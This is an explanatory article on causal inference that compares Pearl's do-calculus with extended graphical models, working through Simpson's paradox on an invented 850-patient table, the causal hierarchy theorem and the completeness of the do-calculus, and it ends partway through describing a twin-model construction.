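# Do-calculus and extended graphical models: how one joint distribution can recommend opposite treatments

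## What the dispute is about and the ideas it rests on

Causal inference is the part of statistics that deals with the consequences of actions, such as how many strokes a drug would prevent if doctors gave it to everyone. The do-calculus is a set of three rules for answering such questions from data collected without an experiment. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, published the rules in 1995. In their notation, do(T = t) means setting a treatment T to the value t from outside, as opposed to observing that T has that value. Extended graphical models are the main alternative. They enlarge an ordinary probability model to cover the situation both with and without the action, without adding a new operator to probability theory.

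The two approaches differ on whether ordinary probability is enough to say what an action will do or a new operator is needed. Predicting the effect of an intervention from data takes assumptions beyond those of a purely associational analysis, as Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) put it in their review *Causal Inference*. All the parties accept this, but they disagree about the language in which to write the assumptions down.

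Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, holds that new notation is unavoidable because the syntax of probability cannot express even the fact that symptoms do not cause diseases. The Cambridge statistician Philip Dawid treats the whole subject as "assisted decision making", and his *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2020) represents an intervention by an extra variable inside the model. Lattimore and Rohde (2019), in *Replacing the do-calculus with Bayes rule*, put the system before and after the intervention into one ordinary model, and get the same answers as the do-calculus in the examples they work through. Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner (2025) make the broadest claim in *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference*, which is that anyone can answer any causal question by writing down a joint probability over all the settings of interest.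 They call the causal toolbox unnecessary but useful, and do not want to abolish it.

### Joint distributions and graphs

A joint distribution gives a probability to every combination of values of a set of variables. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 100 have flu. Eighty of the people with flu have a fever, and so do 90 of the other 900. The joint distribution of flu and fever then has four entries: 0.08 for both, 0.02 for flu alone, 0.09 for fever alone and 0.81 for neither. A conditional distribution comes from filtering, as Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016) explain in *Causal Inference in Statistics*. If we keep only the 170 people with a fever, 80 of them have flu, so P(flu | fever) is about 0.47, compared with 0.10 for flu in the whole group.

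A directed acyclic graph, or DAG, is a set of nodes joined by arrows in which no route along the arrows leads back to its starting point. Each node stands for a variable, and an arrow runs from a parent to a child. Read as a statement about probability, the graph means that the joint distribution is the product of each variable's distribution given its parents.

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

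One of the exercises that Pearl and colleagues set concerns a fatal syndrome Z that also makes a life-prolonging drug T uncomfortable to take. The syndrome influences both drug-taking and death Y, and the drug influences death, so the arrows are Z → T, Z → Y and T → Y. The recipe gives

P(z, t, y) = P(z) P(t | z) P(y | t, z).

The joint distribution can be built from the share of people with the syndrome, then the rate of drug-taking with and without it, then the death rate in each of the four resulting groups.

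This graph joins every pair of variables, so any joint distribution of three variables factorises in this way. A graph restricts the probabilities only through its missing arrows. Removing T → Y, for example, reduces the last factor to P(y | z). Such restrictions also reduce the data needed, because they leave fewer numbers to estimate. Four yes-or-no variables need 15 numbers in general, but only seven if they form a chain in which each depends only on the one before. With 45 patients, the full table of 16 cells would hold an average of about three patients per cell.

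### Reading independence from a graph

Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once we know the third, learning the value of one of the two does not change the distribution of the other. Three small graphs show how this works.

Suppose a drug T lowers blood pressure Z, which affects the risk of a stroke Y, and the drug affects strokes in no other way. The graph is the chain T → Z → Y. Patients who take the drug have fewer strokes overall, but they have the same stroke rate as other patients with the same blood pressure, so T and Y are independent given Z. Now suppose instead that the drug does nothing, and doctors prescribe it according to blood pressure. The graph becomes a fork, T ← Z → Y. Taking the drug and having a stroke are still associated overall, and still independent given Z.

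The third graph, the collider, behaves in the opposite way. Two arrows meet at one node, as when flu and a bladder infection both cause fever. If each illness independently affects 10 per cent of people, and fever occurs exactly when a person has at least one of them, then 19 per cent of people have a fever, and about 53 per cent of those have flu. Everyone with a fever but no bladder infection has flu, compared with only 10 per cent of feverish people who have a bladder infection. A study that recruited only feverish patients would therefore find a strong association between the illnesses, created by the selection, even though they are unrelated in the population.

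*What Is a Causal Graph?* (Dawid, 2024) sets out a mechanical test for larger graphs, called moralisation. To check whether A and B are independent given C, we first delete every node except A, B, C and their ancestors. We then draw a line between any two remaining nodes that share a child but have no arrow between them (an "immorality"), and remove all the arrowheads. If every path from A to B now passes through C, the graph represents the independence. In the example of the two illnesses, if we don't condition on fever, it is deleted at the first step, which leaves the illnesses unconnected and therefore independent. If we do condition on fever, it stays and a line joins the two illnesses because they are its parents, so the independence fails.

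### Different arrows, same distribution

With only two variables, the direction of the arrow makes no difference to the probabilities. With the graph flu → fever, we calculate the joint distribution from P(flu) and P(fever | flu), so the probability of having both is 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08. With fever → flu, we use P(fever) and P(flu | fever) and get 0.17 × 80/170, which is also 0.08. Lattimore and Rohde note that X → Y and X ← Y can each represent any joint distribution of X and Y.

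Graphs that represent the same conditional independencies are Markov equivalent. Two DAGs are equivalent when they have the same skeleton, meaning the same lines once the arrowheads are removed, and the same immoralities. The chain and the fork from the stroke example are equivalent to each other but not to the collider, which has an immorality. Three-variable graphs that join every pair have no immoralities, so they are all equivalent. Lattimore and Rohde can therefore attach two different graphs to one table of 850 patients and arrive at opposite best treatments.

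Dawid concludes that the arrows in a probabilistic DAG have no meaning of their own. He compares them to construction lines on an architect's plan, which help with the drawing but correspond to nothing in the house. This is correct as a point about probability, but in the example of the drug and the strokes, giving everyone the drug prevents strokes if the chain is true and prevents none if the fork is true. The two graphs fit exactly the same joint distributions of T, Z and Y, so no amount of patient data on these three variables could tell them apart. Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out that a modeller may pick any graph in an equivalence class when using it only to list independencies, but that the choice matters when using it to work out what an intervention would do.

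### Seeing a treatment and setting it

The observational distribution is the joint distribution of the variables when nobody interferes with how treatment is chosen. It includes P(y | t), which describes outcomes among the people who happened to take treatment t. The interventional distribution is the one that holds when an outside agent sets the treatment, so P(y | do(T = t)) describes outcomes if everyone had to take t. *The Effects of Interventions*, a later chapter of the textbook by Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, explains that intervening changes the system, while conditioning only narrows attention to some of the cases.

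In the fever example, 20 of the 830 people without a fever have flu, so seeing a normal temperature lowers the probability of flu from 10 per cent to about 2.4 per cent. But bringing everyone's temperature down with ice baths would leave the probability at 10 per cent.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues give a case with three variables, in which Z is how bad a headache is at the start, T the dose of aspirin and Y how long the headache lasts. People with worse headaches take more aspirin, and worse headaches last longer:

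T = Zᵃ × noise, Y = (Zᵇ / Tᶜ) × noise

The exponent c measures how well aspirin works. If c = 0, aspirin has no effect, but people who took more of it still had longer headaches on average because their headaches were worse to begin with. The same association can appear even when the drug works. The three researchers illustrate this with a = 1.5, b = 2.68 and c = 1, plus a little random variation in each quantity. Among people who chose their own dose, the expected duration is then roughly proportional to the dose to the power 0.63, so those who took twice as much had headaches about 55 per cent longer. But assigning everyone twice the dose would halve the expected duration.

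The effect of T on Y is confounded whenever P(y | t) differs from P(y | do(T = t)). Dawid (2014), in *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective*, explains confounding in terms of whether a new patient is comparable with the past patients who were treated. If past patients took aspirin only for really bad headaches, their results are a poor guide for someone with an ordinary headache. Randomisation removes the problem because treatment assigned by a coin toss does not depend on how bad the headache is.

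Pearl shows that the common definition of a confounder, any variable associated with both treatment and outcome, is wrong because it includes variables that lie on the path from treatment to outcome, which confound nothing. In the chain T → Z → Y, blood pressure (Z) is associated with both the drug and strokes, but comparing only patients with equal blood pressure would hide the drug's benefit. In the fork T ← Z → Y, the same comparison is correct. Dawid agrees with Pearl that logic alone does not connect the distribution under one regime with the distribution under another, so somebody has to assume a connection and defend it.

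### The decision rule

Dawid begins from a small decision: a person with a headache wonders whether to take two aspirins. The person chooses the treatment, so it has no probability distribution. The outcome does have one, and it may depend on the choice. Write Pₐ for the distribution of the outcome Y if the person takes action a, and L(y) for the loss the person suffers if the outcome is y. The expected loss of the action is

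L(a) = E[L(Y)], with Y distributed according to Pₐ,

and the rule is to take the action for which this number is smallest. Where the outcome is simply recovery (Y = 1) or no recovery (Y = 0), the rule reduces to choosing the treatment with the larger P(Y = 1 | do(T = t)).

Whatever the loss function, the only probabilities the decision needs are the distributions Pₐ. This remains true when the loss depends on the action as well as the outcome, which Dawid allows. An example is deciding whether to take an umbrella, which has no influence on the rain.

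The rule leaves out some things people often want to know, such as how much longer this particular headache would have lasted without the aspirin. In a model where the log duration has variance σ² with or without the drug, the difference between one person's two log durations has variance 2(1 − ρ)σ², where ρ is the correlation between them. Nobody can observe the same headache both treated and untreated, so no data can reveal ρ. The choice of whether to take the aspirin does not depend on ρ, because changing ρ changes neither the distribution of durations with aspirin nor the distribution without it.

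Finding those distributions when the only records come from people who chose their own treatment requires an invariance assumption, meaning an assumption that some marginal or conditional distribution is the same with and without the intervention. The simplest candidate is P(y | t) itself, but Dawid thinks that assumption is "only very rarely" justifiable, and it is false in the aspirin model. In that model, the distribution of headache severity and the distribution of duration given severity and dose stay the same under the intervention, but the way people pick their dose does not. More data does not remove the need to choose such an assumption. Pearl points out that the influence of a Bayesian's prior beliefs about ordinary parameters tends to fade as the sample grows, while the influence of causal assumptions stays substantial at any sample size.

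## One table of data, two opposite best treatments

Lattimore and Rohde use an invented table of 850 past patients. Each patient received treatment T = 0 or T = 1 and then either recovered (Y = 1) or did not (Y = 0). A third variable, Z, is also 0 or 1 and has no meaning beyond its place in the graph.

| Group | Treatment | Recovered | Did not recover | Patients | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
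| Z = 0 | T = 0 | 50 | 150 | 200 | 0.25 |
| Z = 0 | T = 1 | 180 | 180 | 360 | 0.50 |
| Z = 1 | T = 0 | 200 | 50 | 250 | 0.80 |
| Z = 1 | T = 1 | 36 | 4 | 40 | 0.90 |
| Everyone | T = 0 | 250 | 200 | 450 | 0.556 |
| Everyone | T = 1 | 216 | 184 | 400 | 0.540 |

In both groups, patients on T = 1 recovered more often than those on T = 0, but overall, patients on T = 0 recovered slightly more often. This is possible because a treatment's overall recovery rate is the average of its two group rates, weighted by the share of its patients in each group. Ninety per cent of patients on T = 1 were in the group Z = 0, where recovery is less common on either treatment, compared with 44 per cent of those on T = 0.

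This is Simpson's paradox, in which an association between two variables disappears or changes direction when we split the population into groups. It is named after Edward Simpson, who described it in a 1951 paper, although Karl Pearson had described a related effect in 1899. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives a real example from early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when a larger share of known cases died in Italy than in China, but within every age group the share was larger in China.

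A reversal is possible only if the ranges of group rates for the two treatments overlap. Here the overall rate must lie between 0.25 and 0.80 for T = 0 and between 0.50 and 0.90 for T = 1, so either treatment can come out ahead depending on the mix of patients. If the lower group rate for T = 1 had been above the higher group rate for T = 0, no mix could have reversed the order.

### Two stories about Z

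Suppose Z records how ill patients were on arrival, with Z = 0 for severe cases and Z = 1 for mild ones. Doctors gave T = 1 to 360 of the 560 severe cases (64 per cent) but to only 40 of the 290 mild ones (14 per cent), perhaps because they thought it was the stronger drug. Severity also affects recovery. T = 1 then has the lower overall recovery rate because doctors gave it mostly to severe cases. This is the common-cause case, with arrows Z → T, Z → Y and T → Y.

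Now suppose that Z records whether the patient's fever broke within two days of starting treatment (Z = 1) or not (Z = 0), and that doctors used whichever drug the pharmacy had in stock. The fever broke in 250 of the 450 patients on T = 0 (56 per cent) and in 40 of the 400 on T = 1 (10 per cent). Patients whose fever breaks usually recover. T = 1 seldom breaks a fever but helps in some other way, so patients on T = 1 do better than patients on T = 0 whose fever took the same course. This is the intermediate-variable case, with arrows T → Z, Z → Y and T → Y.

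Both graphs join every pair of variables, so both fit the table perfectly. To choose between them, we need to know something about how Z arose.

Knowing when Z was measured helps but does not settle whether to adjust for it. *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (Pearl, 2013) includes a graph in which Z comes before treatment and we should still ignore it. For example, Z could be a rash that patients have on arrival. An allergy can cause the rash and also make doctors less likely to prescribe one of the drugs, while an infection can cause the rash and also slow recovery. The rash is then a collider, so comparing only patients who have it would create a false association between treatment and recovery. This causal structure can produce exactly the same 850 records, and if it is the true one, the overall recovery rates are the right ones to use.

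### The same rates with different weights

To predict what would happen if everyone received treatment t, both cases use the same formula:

recovery rate = (rate in group Z = 0) × (share of patients in Z = 0) + (rate in group Z = 1) × (share of patients in Z = 1)

They also use the same four group rates from the table. Only the shares differ.

In the common-cause case, giving everyone T = 1 would not change how many people arrive severely ill. The shares of severe and mild cases under either treatment are therefore those of the whole population, P(z), which are 560/850 = 0.659 severe and 290/850 = 0.341 mild.

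T = 0: 0.25 × 0.659 + 0.80 × 0.341 = 0.438

T = 1: 0.50 × 0.659 + 0.90 × 0.341 = 0.636

T = 1 is the better treatment by a wide margin. In the intermediate-variable case, the treatment affects which group a patient is in, so the group shares are P(z | t). These are 200/450 = 0.444 and 250/450 = 0.556 for T = 0, and 0.90 and 0.10 for T = 1.

T = 0: 0.25 × 0.444 + 0.80 × 0.556 = 0.556

T = 1: 0.50 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.540

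Now T = 0 is better. These are the overall rates from the bottom of the table, so this is one of the rare cases in which P(y | t) correctly predicts the result of an intervention.

Both calculations assume that the recovery rates within the groups would stay the same if someone set the treatment from outside. The common-cause calculation also assumes that P(z) would stay the same, while the intermediate-variable calculation assumes that P(z | t) would. The table shows that P(z | t) differs between the treatments, but not whether that difference would remain under the intervention.

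### What a wrong choice costs

If the common-cause case is true and a hospital gives everyone T = 0, the recovery rate is 0.438 instead of 0.636, a loss of about 199 recoveries per 1,000 patients (calculated before rounding). If the intermediate-variable case is true and the hospital gives everyone T = 1, the rate is 0.540 instead of 0.556, a loss of about 16 per 1,000. Wrongly choosing T = 0 therefore loses nearly 13 times as many recoveries as wrongly choosing T = 1.

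The smaller loss is also much less certain. Lattimore and Rohde treat the table's frequencies as exact probabilities, which is reasonable in a worked example. But in a real study of this size, the standard error of the 0.016 difference would be about 0.034, so chance alone could easily produce it. The 0.199 difference is about six times its standard error.

This lopsidedness comes from the particular numbers, and it disappears in a table Pearl uses of 80 patients, 40 in each of two groups. Of the patients who took the drug, 50 per cent recovered, compared with 40 per cent of those who did not take it. In one group the recovery rates were 60 per cent with the drug and 70 per cent without, and in the other they were 20 and 30 per cent. If the groups are men and women, the drug lowers the recovery rate by 10 percentage points. If they are patients with normal and low blood pressure after treatment,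 the drug raises it by 10 points, so choosing the wrong treatment reduces recovery by the same amount in either case.

### Why better in both groups is not enough

The story about Z can change which treatment is best, even though every patient is in one group or the other and T = 1 has the higher recovery rate in both.

This is an argument from dominance. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage described a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Democrats would win the next presidential election, and would also buy it if he knew the Republicans would. Savage concluded that the businessman should buy without waiting for the result. He called this the sure-thing principle, and said he knew of no other principle of its kind that people accept so readily.

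To show what can go wrong, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey changed the story so that the election is for mayor and buying the property would improve the Democrat's chances. Pearl, in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, adds that the businessman believes a Democratic mayor would be a disaster for the city. Buying could then be a good deal after the election, whoever wins, but a terrible one before it.

T = 1 does the same kind of harm in the fever story. Out of 1,000 patients on T = 0, the fever would break in 556 and persist in 444. If we could switch them all to T = 1 without changing whose fever broke, we would gain about 167 recoveries. But the switch also raises the number with a persistent fever from 444 to 900. Those 456 extra patients recover at a rate of 0.50 instead of 0.90, so we lose about 182 recoveries. Overall, T = 1 leads to about 16 fewer recoveries, even though it is better within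 each fever group.

The same effect appeared in real school grades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the average verbal score on the SAT, an American college admission test, rose from 501 in 1992 to 516 in 2002, yet fell within each grade group from A+ to C. Schools had started grading more generously, so students who would earlier have been among the best B students now got an A−, which lowered the average in both groups. Anyone who looked only at the separate grades would have concluded that students were getting worse.

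Pearl repairs the principle by requiring that the action not change the relative sizes of the groups. Under that condition, an action that makes an outcome more likely in every group must also make it more likely overall, because the overall probabilities with and without the action are averages with the same weights. In the common-cause case, the advantage of T = 1 is 0.25 in one group and 0.10 in the other, so the overall advantage lies between those figures for any mixture of severe and mild patients. The dominance argument is valid there, but the condition fails in the intermediate-variable case, where the treatment changes the relative sizes of the groups.

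Jeffrey had proposed a stricter condition, that the groups be statistically independent of the action. This would rule out the argument in both cases, since T and Z are strongly associated in the table whatever Z means. Pearl considers this overkill, and I think the severity example supports his view. T and Z are associated there because doctors used to give T = 1 to the sickest patients, and a hospital that gives everyone the same drug no longer chooses treatment by severity.

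Christensen (2014) gives a more practical answer in *Comment*, that we can base a choice only on what we know when we make it. Nobody knows before giving the drug whether a patient's fever will break, so the rates within the fever groups cannot guide the prescription. A doctor can, however, observe severity beforehand. Even without a record of it, the doctor should average the rates for severe and mild cases, weighted by their shares among the patients to be treated.

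People disagree about why the reversal seems so strange. Pearl argues that we read the rates as effects, and we know that no drug could harm both men and women but help people in general. Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay (2021), in *Simpson's Paradox*, think the surprise has nothing to do with causes. In earlier work, Bandyopadhyay and other colleagues pointed out that the surprise also arises with marbles. Big marbles can be red more often than small ones in each of two bags, but less often once the bags are combined. Only 12 per cent of the students they surveyed knew that the group comparisons do not determine the combined one. This disagreement is about psychology and does not affect the choice of treatment.

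### Armistead's criticism

Pearl advises ignoring Z and using the overall rates when Z is an intermediate variable. Armistead (2014), in *Resurrecting the Third Variable*, calls this too hasty. He argues that a third variable, causal or not, can reveal something important about the treatment, the study design or unmeasured variables. Researchers should therefore examine it carefully before they accept either the overall rates or the rates within each level of Z, since sometimes both sets are informative and sometimes neither is trustworthy.

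Christensen's comment in the same issue of *The American Statistician* shows how a third variable can reveal a study's design. In Pearl's table of 80 patients, each combination of group and treatment has either 10 or 30 patients. Christensen takes this as strong evidence that the researchers fixed those numbers in advance. If they did, the group shares reflect the researchers' plan rather than the drug's effect on blood pressure, and the overall rates could mislead even in the intermediate-variable case. The fever calculation has the same weakness, because its share of 0.10 is meaningful only if the 400 patients on T = 1 are a fair sample of people who take T = 1.

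In an article published alongside Armistead's, Pearl declares the paradox "resolved" because we can now explain the surprise, say which graphs allow a reversal and prove which rates to use in each. He agrees that sometimes neither set of rates is right, because another common cause of treatment and outcome remains. Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay could find no such case among the published examples of the paradox, and wonder whether such cases are only a mathematical curiosity. That seems too optimistic, because if doctors considered age as well as severity when they prescribed, and age affects recovery, both the overall and the within-group rates could be wrong.

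Both sets can be informative, as Armistead claims, when there is more than one question to answer. Pearl (2016), in *Simpson's Paradox*, a blog post replying to several critics, gives the example of smallpox inoculation, which could itself kill people but reduced deaths overall by preventing the disease. The risk from the inoculation itself is a direct effect, and the change in all deaths is the total effect. One critic, the philosopher S. Memetea, objects that the paradox is not fully resolved until the analyst has a way to choose which effect to study. Pearl replies that investigators are fairly good at deciding which question they want to answer.

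A hospital that must give everyone T = 0 or everyone T = 1 needs to know the total effect, and Armistead's argument does not change which treatment it should choose. The within-group rates would be more useful to someone developing a new treatment, because they suggest that T = 1 has a benefit unrelated to fever and might work better alongside a drug that brings fever down. The recovery rate of 0.90 among patients on T = 1 whose fever broke is encouraging, but it comes from only 40 people, who may have been healthier to begin with. The hospital would need to test the combination, since none of the 850 patients received it.

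## The do-operator and the rules of the do-calculus

Each calculation for the 850 patients began with an assumption about Z's causal role, then judged which proportions would stay the same if someone else set the treatment. Pearl's do-operator makes the second step mechanical. To represent do(T = t) on a causal graph, we delete every arrow into T, fix T at the value t, and keep the distribution of every other variable given its parents. This describes a surgical intervention, which changes only how the treatment gets its value.

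In the 1940s, econometricians represented interventions by changing an equation in a system, which Robert Strotz and Herman Wold called "wiping out" in 1960. Pearl credits the link with graphs to a slide that Peter Spirtes showed at a congress in Uppsala in 1991, according to *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020). The slide illustrated how a causal diagram changes when someone manipulates a variable.

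In the common-cause case, intervening on T removes Z → T and leaves Z → Y ← T, because doctors no longer choose the treatment by severity. In the intermediate-variable case, no arrow points into T, so the graph stays the same.

### The truncated factorisation

Under do(T = t), we take the usual product of each variable's distribution given its parents, leave out the factor for T and put T = t in the others. The result is the truncated factorisation:

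P(all other variables | do(T = t)) = product of P(v | parents of v) over every variable except T

For the two readings of the table, this gives

Common cause: P(z, y | do(T = t)) = P(z) P(y | t, z)

Intermediate variable: P(z, y | do(T = t)) = P(z | t) P(y | t, z)

Summing these over the two values of Z gives the weighted averages that favoured T = 1 in the first case and T = 0 in the second.

Keeping a factor assumes that the intervention doesn't change it, and any of these invariance assumptions could be false. Keeping P(z) would be a mistake if severe patients heard about a hospital-wide order to use one drug and went elsewhere. Keeping P(z | t) assumes that the drug would break fevers as often under the order as it did when pharmacy stock decided who got it.

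In both cases, the recovery rates within the groups, P(y | t, z), stay the same. In the severity example, these rates would change if doctors had been choosing the strongest of the severe patients for T = 1, because the other severe patients would do worse on it. In the aspirin example, Mlodozeniec and colleagues defend the corresponding assumption by arguing that people's physiology is the same whoever chooses the dose.

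In the common-cause case, conditioning on T = t divides the joint probability P(z, t, y) by P(t), while intervening divides it by P(t | z). Dividing by P(t | z) makes each patient on T = 1 also represent patients of the same severity who did not get it. Doctors gave T = 1 to 360 of the 560 severe cases, so each of the 360 counts as 1.56 patients, and their 180 recoveries count as 280. Only 40 of the 290 mild cases got T = 1, so each counts as 7.25 patients, and their 36 recoveries count as 261. The total is 541 recoveries out of 850, or 0.636, as before. If no mild case had received T = 1, no patient could represent the mild cases and the calculation would be impossible.

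### The three rules

The do-calculus works on individual probabilities instead of the whole joint distribution. *Causal inference with Bayes rule* (Lattimore and Rohde, 2019) gives a simplified version for an intervention on a single variable T. Z and W stand for any other variables, and either may be absent.

Rule 1 lets us drop the observation w, so that P(y | do(t), z, w) = P(y | do(t), z), if Y and W are independent given Z and T in the graph without the arrows into T.

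Rule 2 replaces an action with an observation. If Y and T are independent given Z in the graph without the arrows out of T, then P(y | do(t), z) = P(y | t, z).

Rule 3 is for dropping an action. We can replace P(y | do(t), z) with P(y | z) if Y and T are independent given Z in the graph without the arrows into T, and Z is not a descendant of T.

Rule 1 is ordinary conditional independence in the system after the intervention. If recovery on a given drug depends only on severity, then once we know a patient's severity, their postcode doesn't help us predict recovery.

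To apply Rule 2, we remove the arrows out of T, which removes all the effects of the treatment. Any remaining association between T and Y must have another source, such as a common cause. If none remains once we condition on Z, the association in the data at each value of Z is entirely the effect of the treatment, so observing T = t and setting T = t give the same distribution of Y at that value of Z.

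Rule 3 removes the arrows into T, so any remaining dependence between T and Y comes from the treatment's effect. If T and Y are independent in the resulting graph, the treatment has no influence on Y and we can ignore it.

The condition about descendants is needed because Z may be evidence of who took the treatment. Suppose doctors tend to give frail patients a drug that lowers blood pressure, and both frailty and blood pressure affect the risk of a stroke. When doctors choose who gets the drug, low blood pressure is a sign that a patient is on it and therefore probably frail. When everyone must take the drug, low blood pressure is no longer a sign of frailty. The stroke rate among people with the same blood pressure can therefore differ between the two situations, even though the drug affects strokes only through blood pressure.

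The general rules apply to sets of variables and allow other interventions to be already in force. Huang and Valtorta showed in *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* (2006) that Rule 1 is redundant in this form. Whenever Rule 1 lets us drop an observation of W, Rule 2 lets us replace it with an action that sets W, and Rule 3 then lets us drop the action.

### Deriving the two formulas

In the common-cause case, the derivation takes three lines:

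P(y | do(t)) = Σ_z P(y | do(t), z) P(z | do(t)) (ordinary probability)

= Σ_z P(y | do(t), z) P(z) (Rule 3)

= Σ_z P(y | t, z) P(z) (Rule 2)

Rule 3 applies because removing Z → T leaves the graph Z → Y ← T. The two arrows meet at Y, which we have not conditioned on, so Z and T are independent. Rule 2 applies because removing T → Y leaves the fork T ← Z → Y, in which T and Y are independent given Z. The last line contains no do(), so we can calculate it from the table.

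In the intermediate-variable case, removing the arrows out of T leaves T connected to nothing. It is then independent of Y without conditioning on anything, and Rule 2 gives the answer in one step:

P(y | do(t)) = P(y | t) (Rule 2)

= Σ_z P(y | t, z) P(z | t) (ordinary probability)

Neither derivation works for the other graph. In the fever story, the arrow T → Z remains after the intervention, so we cannot use Rule 3 to replace P(z | do(t)) with P(z). In the severity story, the fork still connects T and Y when we do not condition on Z, so we cannot use Rule 2 to replace P(y | do(t)) with P(y | t).

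The common-cause derivation works for any Z that meets two conditions, which Pearl calls the back-door criterion. Z must contain no descendant of T, and it must block every path between T and Y that starts with an arrow into T. Rule 3 requires the first condition, and Rule 2 requires the second. The rash from the earlier example fails the second condition because it is a collider. If we ignore the rash, Rule 2 gives P(y | t), the overall recovery rate.

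### What the arrows add

Neither of the two graphs for the table implies any independences, but they differ in what they imply about interventions. When there are no hidden common causes, Bareinboim and colleagues define a causal graph by three conditions. First, every interventional distribution must factorise according to the graph. Second, once we have fixed a variable's parents, intervening on anything else must not affect that variable. Third, fixing the parents at certain values must give the variable the same distribution as observing them at those values.

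An ordinary probabilistic graph has to satisfy only the first condition, and only for the observational distribution. The other two conditions cause the disagreement over the table. If there is no arrow from T to Z, the share of patients with Z = 1 must stay at 34 per cent when everyone gets T = 1. If T is the only parent of Z, the share must become 10 per cent, the observed share among patients who got T = 1. Both numbers can be calculated from the observational distribution, and an experiment would show which applies.

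The same thing happens when the graphs do imply an independence. Bareinboim and colleagues compare X → Z → Y with the reversed chain X ← Z ← Y. Suppose that in the first chain X is a fair coin toss, Z is a copy of X that is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and Y is a copy of Z with the same error rate. The reversed chain has the same joint distribution if Y is the coin toss and the copying runs the other way with the same error rate. In both chains, X and Y are independent given Z. But setting X to 1 makes Y equal 1 with probability 0.82 in the first chain, and leaves that probability at 0.5 in the reversed one.

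### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that this problem is general. They work with structural causal models, in which each variable is a function of some of the others and of background factors that have a probability distribution. Such a model determines probabilities at three levels: observational, interventional and counterfactual. Counterfactual probabilities concern what would have happened to the same people under a different treatment. The causal hierarchy theorem is that, for almost every structural causal model, knowing everything at one level does not determine everything at the next.

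"Almost" here means that if we drew a model at random from any smooth distribution over the possible models, the probability of drawing an exception would be zero. One exception is a model in which a coin toss decides X and Y always copies X. In that model, observations and experiments together determine every counterfactual.

Whatever the true model is, though, another model has the same observational distribution but different interventional ones. Where the variables are associated, the proof uses a rival model in which a single hidden factor determines all of them and none affects any other. For the 850 patients, the hidden factor would be a patient's type. One type, with 180 members, has Z = 0, takes T = 1 without intervention, and recovers regardless of any intervention. With eight types, one for each cell of the table, the model reproduces the table exactly, but the treatment has no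 effect, and 466 of the 850 patients (55 per cent) would recover on either drug. This model is medically far-fetched, but it gives a third answer from the same data.

We can't infer a drug's effect from a lack of association either. Suppose half the patients take a drug and half recover, with no association between the two. The drug may do nothing, but Bareinboim and colleagues also construct a model, consistent with these figures, in which a quarter of patients would recover only with the drug and never take it when left alone. In that model, giving the drug to everyone would raise the recovery rate from 50 to 75 per cent.

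The theorem applies only to someone who has the data and no causal assumptions, so it does not rule out causal inference. It also has no bearing on how to write the assumptions down. A probability model that covers patients both with and without the intervention already includes the link between the two that the data lack, so the theorem does not count against such a model.

### When the rules cannot remove the do()

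If the graph is correct and we have data on every variable in it, the truncated factorisation gives the effect of any intervention, provided every combination of values has positive probability. The rules become useful when some variables are missing from the data, because the product then contains factors we cannot estimate.

Some causal effects cannot be computed from the graph and the observational distribution. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example in which half the patients take a treatment, and a hidden factor may influence both that choice and recovery. Of those who take the treatment, 25 per cent recover, compared with 80 per cent of those who do not. In one model, everyone who would normally decline the treatment would recover if they had to take it, so treating everybody gives a recovery rate of 62.5 per cent. In another model with the same graph and the same observational distribution,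 treating everybody gives a rate of 25 per cent. The effect is therefore not identifiable, and no valid derivation can remove the do(), because it would have to give the same number for both models.

The converse, that the rules can remove the do() whenever the effect is identifiable, is harder to prove. Pearl conjectured this property, called completeness, and he and Ilya Shpitser proved it in 2006, as did Huang and Valtorta independently. Huang and Valtorta started from an algorithm that they had already shown to fail only when an effect is not identifiable, and showed that Rules 2 and 3, together with ordinary probability, can reproduce its every step. So if the rules cannot remove the do(), the graph and the observational distribution do not determine the effect, and identifying it would require an experiment, more variables or stronger assumptions. Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*,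 wrote that these results and the accompanying algorithms close "the chapter of nonparametric identification of causal effects".

*On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability* (Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash, 2026) confirms that the do-calculus is complete when we have the full observational distribution, but shows that completeness can fail when we have only parts of it. The paper's example uses the graph W ← X ← U → Z → T, where U is hidden. Separate datasets cover X with Z, X with T, and Z with W, and the question is how W and T are related.

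For a simple family of models with two-valued variables, the W–T correlation is the X–T correlation times the Z–W correlation, divided by the X–Z correlation. If these are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, the W–T correlation is 0.05. If X and Z are uncorrelated, the W–T correlation is zero, but the formula gives zero divided by zero. The data determine the W–T correlation in every case, but no single formula built from addition, subtraction, multiplication and division covers all cases, and the rules of the do-calculus can produce only such formulas. This limitation does not affect the analysis of the 850 patients, whose table gives the full joint distribution of T, Z and Y.

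## Intervention as a second copy of the system in one probability model

We can put the system with and without the intervention into one ordinary probability model. One copy of the system is for past patients, whose doctors chose the treatment, and the other is for a new patient, whose treatment someone sets from outside. Lattimore and Rohde give a four-step procedure, CausalBayesConstruct, for building this model from a causal graph. We can then derive the effect of the intervention with the ordinary rules of probability instead of graph rules.

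### Building the twin model

In the common-cause case, where Z is severity on arrival, the steps are as follows.

1. Draw the graph for the past patients, with arrows Z → T, Z → Y and T → Y, and repeat it for each of the 850 records.
2. Give each conditional distribution its own unknown parameter. Here γ is the share of mild cases, φ_z is the probability that doctors give T = 1 to a patient in group z, and ψ_t,z is the recovery rate on treatment t in group z.
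3. Draw the system again as it would be after the intervention. Mark the new variables with a star, fix T* at the chosen treatment t*, and leave out any arrow into T*.
4. Connect every parameter except the treatment's to the second copy. So γ now governs both Z and Z*, and ψ governs both Y and Y*, but φ governs only T.

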